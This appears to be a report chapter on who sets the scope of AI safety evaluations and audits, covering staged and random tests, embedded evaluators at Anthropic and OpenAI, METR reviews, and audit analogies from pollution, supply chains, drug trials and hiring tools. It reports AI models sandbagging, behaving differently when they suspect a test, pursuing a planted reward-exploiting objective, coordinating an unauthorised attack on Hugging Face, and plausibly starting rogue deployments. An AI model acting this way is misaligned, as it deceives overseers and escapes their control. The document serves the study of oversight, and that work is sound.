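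Anthropic saw Fable work around its restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. The monitors scan in bulk because a random sample of 2,100 responses, one for each scenario in the audit, would have at most a 19% chance of including a single case.

Reading real conversations shows how often ordinary things go wrong, which a list of scenarios can't. But dangerous opportunities seldom come up in ordinary work. If a model would help plan a coup but nobody has asked it to, no random sample of its conversations will show this, however large. A written scenario can test for it directly, so staged tests are better for rare situations with serious consequences.

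Companies also combine the two. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It also tested the model on what it calls "challenging requests drawn from production" and on requests from human red-teamers. The word "challenging" suggests that OpenAI chose the production requests for their risk, so the results show how Astra handles hard cases but not how often it gives users a harmful answer.

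### When the model recognises a test

Anthropic also used random selection in the September card to check for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. It drew 500 transcripts from tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and a grading model found no real sign of sandbagging in any of them. By the rule of three, the 500 clean transcripts would put the rate of visible sandbagging below about 0.6%. But that limit covers only sandbagging that occurs in these tests and that the grader can recognise.

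A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks a real person is asking. Anthropic estimated from internal activity that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, considered that it might be in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In the September audit, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had grown dependent on it. It behaved well, and nothing in the conversation mentioned testing, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". A model produces these translations, and they can be wrong.

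Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 30% of test scenarios as tests, the measured rate is 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. The error would remain even if the tester drew scenarios at random from a complete list of everything the model might encounter, and drawing more of them would only make the estimate of 0.2% more precise. A random sample of scenarios gives a random sample of the model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it thinks it is being tested.

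The error can also make the model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 appeared to conclude that its surroundings were fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and then complied anyway. If it complied because nothing seemed to be at stake, the test overstated the danger.

Testers can try to make scenarios more convincing. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to include realistic names and background, and added a classifier that sends back anything implausible before the tested model sees it. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. It is unclear whether they also reduced unspoken suspicion. The more realistic scenarios also placed the temptations later and surrounded them with dull material, so some models missed them. This partly explains why several models took fewer drastic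 actions on their own initiative. Some clues can't be removed. For example, a scenario that tests whether a model abuses unusual power has to give it that power, which is itself suspicious.

### Letting a rival choose the tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. Each company normally chose the tests for its own models, but in this exercise a competitor chose them.

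Anthropic tested for flattery, sabotage, self-preservation and help with misuse. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model appeared seriously misaligned.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them. On OpenAI's factual questions, the models avoided many errors by declining to answer in up to 70% of cases. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming in extreme scenarios designed to tempt them into it. According to VentureBeat's summary, the two sets of results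 showed that reasoning models resisted attempts to get round their safeguards better than general chat models did.

This comes close to assigning the review to an adversary, since each company stood to gain commercially if its rival was embarrassed. Each also had a reason to hold back, because the rival was testing its models at the same time. The arrangement changed who picked the scenarios, but both companies used tests they had developed for their own purposes, and neither could know what the other's tests had missed.

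### Planting a fault to see who finds it

A red team that reports three faults may have missed others. One way to estimate how many is to plant some faults and see what share the reviewers catch. If someone hides ten faults in the archive of 1,000 transcripts and the reviewers find six of them, along with three genuine ones, their catch rate is about 60%. That suggests there are about five genuine faults in all, two of which the reviewers missed. The estimate assumes that the planted and genuine faults are equally hard to find.

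Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to a whole model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden objective: to give answers that the reward models used in training would score highly, even by exploiting those models' flaws. They invented the flaws, which were the same kind of planted quirk that Dietz and colleagues later used to test their honest persona. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

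Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and they combined conversations with the model, searches of the data and tools for reading its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer does, and it failed. One team's failure doesn't show that the task is impossible with so little access.

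The experiment measures how often a faulty system would pass review, which an ordinary clean result leaves unknown. If one team in four misses a fault of this kind, a reader who initially thought a model was 50% likely to have one should lower that to 20% after a clean review. But four teams are too few for much confidence in that figure, because with three successes out of four, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

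A company that tests its reviewers with planted faults also chooses which faults to plant. If it plants only the kinds its staff already know how to look for, the catch rate will be high but won't apply to other kinds. Marks and colleagues planted one objective in one model, so their result is weak evidence of how well the same teams would find a rare sandbox escape or a weakness that appears only in Korean.

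## Who sets the scope when outsiders audit an AI company?

Outside auditors can bring their own questions and methods, but they depend on the AI company for almost everything they examine. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and see material that few outsiders had seen.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, points out that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many of these risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere it uses the model. A tester who receives only the finished model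 can attack it in any way and still learn nothing about these risks.

### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work on this basis. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

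METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

Employee-like access mainly changes who picks the evidence. An evaluator that must request each document can ask only for those it knows or guesses exist, and each request reveals to the company what the evaluator is looking for. If the evaluator can search the company's systems itself, it may find things nobody thought to mention.

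The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent. In September, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set an agenda before it announced any assessors. In September it published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

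| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms that limit the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
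| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | OpenAI selected the run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI and METR each choose part of what METR's assessment examines. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI picked its largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The largest run may well be where problems are most likely, so the choice does not obviously favor OpenAI. But a clean result would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other runs.

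Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will see a few models, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the staff. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

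OpenAI has not released at least one of the models, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about unreleased models. If a test for deception worked on three released models but failed on the unreleased one, the public report could describe only the three successes. Transluce will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management would still learn of the failure.

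Transluce will also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. This addresses a problem from Dye's work on disclosure, in which a company can safely stay silent because outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to hide. If readers knew only that Transluce had examined 12 tests, they might assume there were no others worth seeing. Knowing that OpenAI had refused to share three more would let them ask why.

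Apollo negotiated similar terms for information from employees. It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

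Several researchers thought OpenAI had promised more. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

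These limits affect what assessors know to ask for. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing", but an employee worried about a particular model may be reluctant to say so if the company will hear about the conversation first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

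The timetable also gives OpenAI some influence. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Assessors who hope for better access in the broader assessment have a reason to avoid disputes over access during the pilot.

### What the law requires

The law leaves most of these terms to the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models, including by attacking them, but it doesn't require them to let an outside auditor set the scope. Under Article 92, however, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the developer hasn't provided enough information to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer then no longer chooses what to examine, and the Commission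 can request access to the model and its source code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by accurately describing a very narrow review. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, is a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators and has no legal force of its own.

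### A review that companies could leave quietly

METR had carried out several voluntary reviews before Anthropic and OpenAI announced these arrangements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

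METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

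Until a company approved the release of its information, however, it could withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public, which is called a *silent exit*. Suppose ten companies join a review and four have a serious problem. If three of those four leave silently, the report covers seven companies and finds a problem in one of them, or 14%, when the true share was 40%. A sceptical reader could count each departure as a bad sign if the report named the companies that left, but after a silent exit the reader can't tell a company that left from one that METR never approached.

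Nothing suggests that any company left this review. The four that stayed accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. So a report can still contain bad news when companies are allowed to leave silently.

A company's option to leave can influence a review even if no company uses it, because the assessor knows that a company under too much pressure may leave. METR says its need for good working relationships affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and many smaller decisions. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

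Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editorial caution. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a regulator or customer would find it hard to learn from the report which of the four companies monitored its agents worst. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note, so a passage that mentions no redaction may still have been redacted.

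### An investigation that grew from two days to six

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking benchmark coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI invited three people from AI safety organisations to investigate at its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

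OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. Their seven questions covered matters such as the order of events, how the agents worked together and why they joined in. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, and what it planned to do next. The report therefore contains a good deal about the agents during that week in July but very little about how well OpenAI responded.

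Some of the datasets that OpenAI supplied included activity after July 13. The investigators left that activity out of every graph because the agreed scope ended on that date.

The plan allowed two days on site, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clarify those questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete in some respects, and OpenAI invited them back again on August 15 and 16 and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts.

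The final evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR says the broader datasets greatly increased the report's scientific value. The extra visits also corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a phase in a shared project. On the third visit, they learned that it referred to an agent, usually one that had helped organise much of the work. A report written after the planned two days could have contained this mistake.

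Even the larger collection left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to choose what to read themselves and delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

To answer one question, the investigators sampled 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the organising agent. That is 30%, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 49%. The estimate applies to the collection of runs they sampled from. If OpenAI's method of gathering transcripts had favoured agents close to the organiser, the random sample would have had the same bias, so the investigators needed to know how OpenAI had built the collection.

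OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. After OpenAI commented, they also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

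METR took no payment for the work, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for its experiments. METR says it was aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage other companies from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. It stands by its main claims. Its concern is reasonable, since OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, let alone invite METR back twice. But METR also got the wider data only because OpenAI was willing to provide it.

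### A public claim and a private one

METR's assessment, published in November, had the most access to confidential records and the heaviest redactions. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

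METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The report opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

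The redactions matter because the benchmark evidence supports quite different conclusions. METR's main analysis put the speed-up at about 1.9 times. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. METR's team chose about two partly because of evidence that readers can't see, and the team wasn't unanimous. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

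METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

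Anthropic's public sentence matched its best private guess, so it was not a lie. But a factor of 1.1 is also less than two, and readers of the public version could not know that the company thought it might already have passed the mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

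Someone with only the public report could not have made this comparison, and Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to suppress it. METR was therefore able to publish an awkward finding about the company's choice of words, but the heavy redactions kept readers from checking most of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

### How much should the auditor choose?

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to adjust the scope of an audit as they learn more, as well as set their own criteria. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, METR could not have specified the right dataset in advance, because it discovered what was missing only by working with the first one. If it had been limited to the original two days and data, it would have had to publish with its questions about the datasets unanswered.

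But an audit's scope can also shrink, as when METR's work at Anthropic lost a planned check on how much computing power went to safety research. Companies also have practical reasons to want limits, since an open-ended audit takes up the time of staff who may be dealing with the incident the auditors are studying. A workable compromise is to let either side propose changes and have the auditor publish every change and who asked for it. Transluce's promise to list granted and declined requests partly does this.

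Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation, argued in September 2026 that outsiders should produce new evidence instead of verifying what companies claim. An auditor who only verifies claims lets the company choose what gets examined, because the company decides what to claim. If the company says nothing about how its agents behave during training, even an honest verification won't cover that behavior.

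Another limit of verification is that showing an argument is weak doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to surveys like it. Testing the conclusion itself requires measurement, which METR later tried to do for the speed of research.

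OpenAI describes part of its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with independent teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. But the capability is still an agreed topic, and Cotra's argument applies more strongly to questions that the company has not thought to ask or would rather avoid.

Verifying a company's claims is useful because they are precise and on record, so an auditor can show when one is wrong. The comparison between "less than two" and 1.97 came from checking a public claim against private records. It is easier to evaluate than METR's own estimate of the speed-up, which rests on a difficult analysis and redacted evidence. If auditors produced only new evidence, the companies' existing claims would go unchecked. It makes sense for auditors to do both, and to decide for themselves how to divide their time.

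Some critics think the terms hardly matter because the reviewers aren't independent to begin with. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job.

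METR responds to such concerns with a conflict-of-interest policy and a promise to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It is funded by donations, although AI companies provide model access and computing credits. Its record in 2026 counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that it only wants to please the companies. It said publicly that Anthropic's argument in February was inadequate, that the company's August wording was less informative than it could have been, and that four companies' agents could plausibly have started a rogue deployment.

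The criticism is stronger when applied to what METR leaves out, because METR says that relationships affected those choices. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious problem, and that an evaluator unconcerned about relationships would report it 90% of the time. If the report mentions no serious problem, the probability falls to about 9%. If restraint and redaction cut the chance of reporting the problem to 60%, the probability falls only to about 29%. METR says that the claims it held back were weak and marginal, so the effect on serious problems may be much smaller, but outsiders cannot measure it.

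The companies' main argument for redaction is that full disclosure would itself cause harm. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up, Brinsa reports. This is a serious safety argument, because publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. It is also convenient for a company with competitors, and readers who can't see the redacted passages can't tell how much of the motive is commercial.

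An outsider who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can help readers judge the redactions. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their general nature and scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Such a review tells readers whether someone who has seen the redacted material thinks the company was right to withhold it. This works only if the evaluator is willing to object, and an evaluator that sets a high bar for contesting redactions will object less often.

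## What happens when the audited party picks the auditor or the evidence?

Outsiders can't tell how far a working relationship softens an AI evaluator's report, because they rarely have a second measurement to compare it with. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study by economists working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, compared auditors' readings with a second set of readings from the same chimneys and drains. It covered both auditors hired by the plants and auditors assigned by the researchers.

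### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the group the experiment covered hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured a fixed list of air and water pollutants. The plant chose the auditor but not what the auditor measured. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

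The low price of audits suggested that auditors were skipping some of the work. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

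- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

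The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked some of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

The recheck showed that auditors hired by the plants were making up numbers. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported 93% of plants within the legal limit and 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% just below it. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

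The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained. Assigned auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 points less often at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

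About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when it was over ten times. A few extreme readings account for part of the estimated reduction. It drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

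The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when these bonuses began. But something else could have changed at the same time, and assigned auditors had been reporting more pollution from the start, before any bonus existed. Tentative evidence suggests that the rechecks also had a separate effect. After the colleges rechecked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor became more accurate at plants that hired them directly.

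Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If audits were rechecked but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win the next contract. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

A laboratory experiment separates some effects of choosing an auditor from those of paying one. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an article in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, is about audits of suppliers' social responsibility, such as how they treat their workers. Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play auditors and suppliers over six rounds. The auditor saw a set of plates, some damaged, which gave an imperfect indication of whether the supplier was good or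 bad, and then reported the supplier as one or the other. Suppliers earned more from a good report, and a non-profit organisation gained if the report was accurate.

In one version, a supplier chose and paid its auditor. In another, it paid an auditor the researchers had assigned to it at random. In the last, it neither chose nor paid the auditor. The table shows how often auditors reported that the supplier was good.

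| Supplier's role | First study | Second study | Second study, when the evidence pointed to a bad supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses and pays | 74% | 69% | 42% |
| Only pays | 60% | 64% | 20% |
| Neither | 64% | 62% | 21% |

The evidence was equally favourable on average in all three versions. In the first study, having the supplier pay the auditor made no significant difference, but letting the supplier choose the auditor as well raised the share of good reports by 14 percentage points compared with payment alone. In the second study, the overall differences could be due to chance, but auditors chosen by the supplier were clearly more lenient when the evidence against the supplier was strong.

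Suppliers looked for lenient auditors. They could see each auditor's past reports, and auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time got the more profitable match in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for the rest. That match saved an auditor 50 tokens in the first study and 25 in the second, while a false report carried only a 5% chance of losing 25 tokens. Pensamiento and Valdés calculate that a purely selfish auditor would always give a good report when the supplier could choose, so auditors showed some restraint even at 74%.

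The auditors chosen by suppliers were no more likely than other auditors to believe that the supplier was good. They recognised the bad evidence and excused it. Those who said they felt obligated to the supplier were the most lenient, which suggests that gratitude as well as money influenced them.

Only about 190 people played auditors across the two studies, and most were around 20 years old. The researchers formed new groups in every round, so nobody developed a long relationship with a client, and the auditors received the evidence without having to search for it. The researchers also didn't test a version in which the supplier chose the auditor and somebody else paid.

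Evidence from real audits is less reassuring about payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, and when an auditor had visited the same factory before. These data can't isolate the effect of payment the way the laboratory game does, because suppliers that pay for their own audits may also have more say over who conducts them, or differ in other ways.

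### What readers of the antidepressant trials didn't see

Even honest tests can mislead if readers see only some of the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies register every trial they intend to use to support an application and state in advance how they will measure the outcome. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these records as a complete list of trials. They searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, which included 12,564 patients in total.

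| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials would by itself have raised the positive share only to 73%. The rest of the increase came from 11 trials that journals presented as positive although the FDA had not. In those trials, the outcome that the company had named in advance showed no significant effect. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

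The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Patients on the drugs improved more than patients on a placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, compared with 0.31 in the full record. The FDA's figures for the published trials give 0.37, so the missing trials account for somewhat more than half of the exaggeration and altered reporting accounts for the rest. Turner and colleagues couldn't establish who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted unfavourable results, or journals may have rejected them.

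### A law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves companies to judge whether they need an audit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

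The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and disagree in good faith about whether they need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight either employer gives the output.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs to comply. The researchers introduced the term *null compliance* because an employer without a report might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have decided that its software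 wasn't covered. As in Dye's model of disclosure, a missing report doesn't prove that the employer is hiding an unfavorable result.

The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer may have a financial reason to withhold a poor result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case.

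A later and larger collection looks less one-sided. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Most individual ratios could still be high, because a single audit can contain ratios for many groups, but some employers do publish unfavourable figures.

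The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, even if little or none of the data is its own. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing.

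Suppose another 50 people in the example above applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that assigning every applicant with missing data to one group is extreme. If those applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

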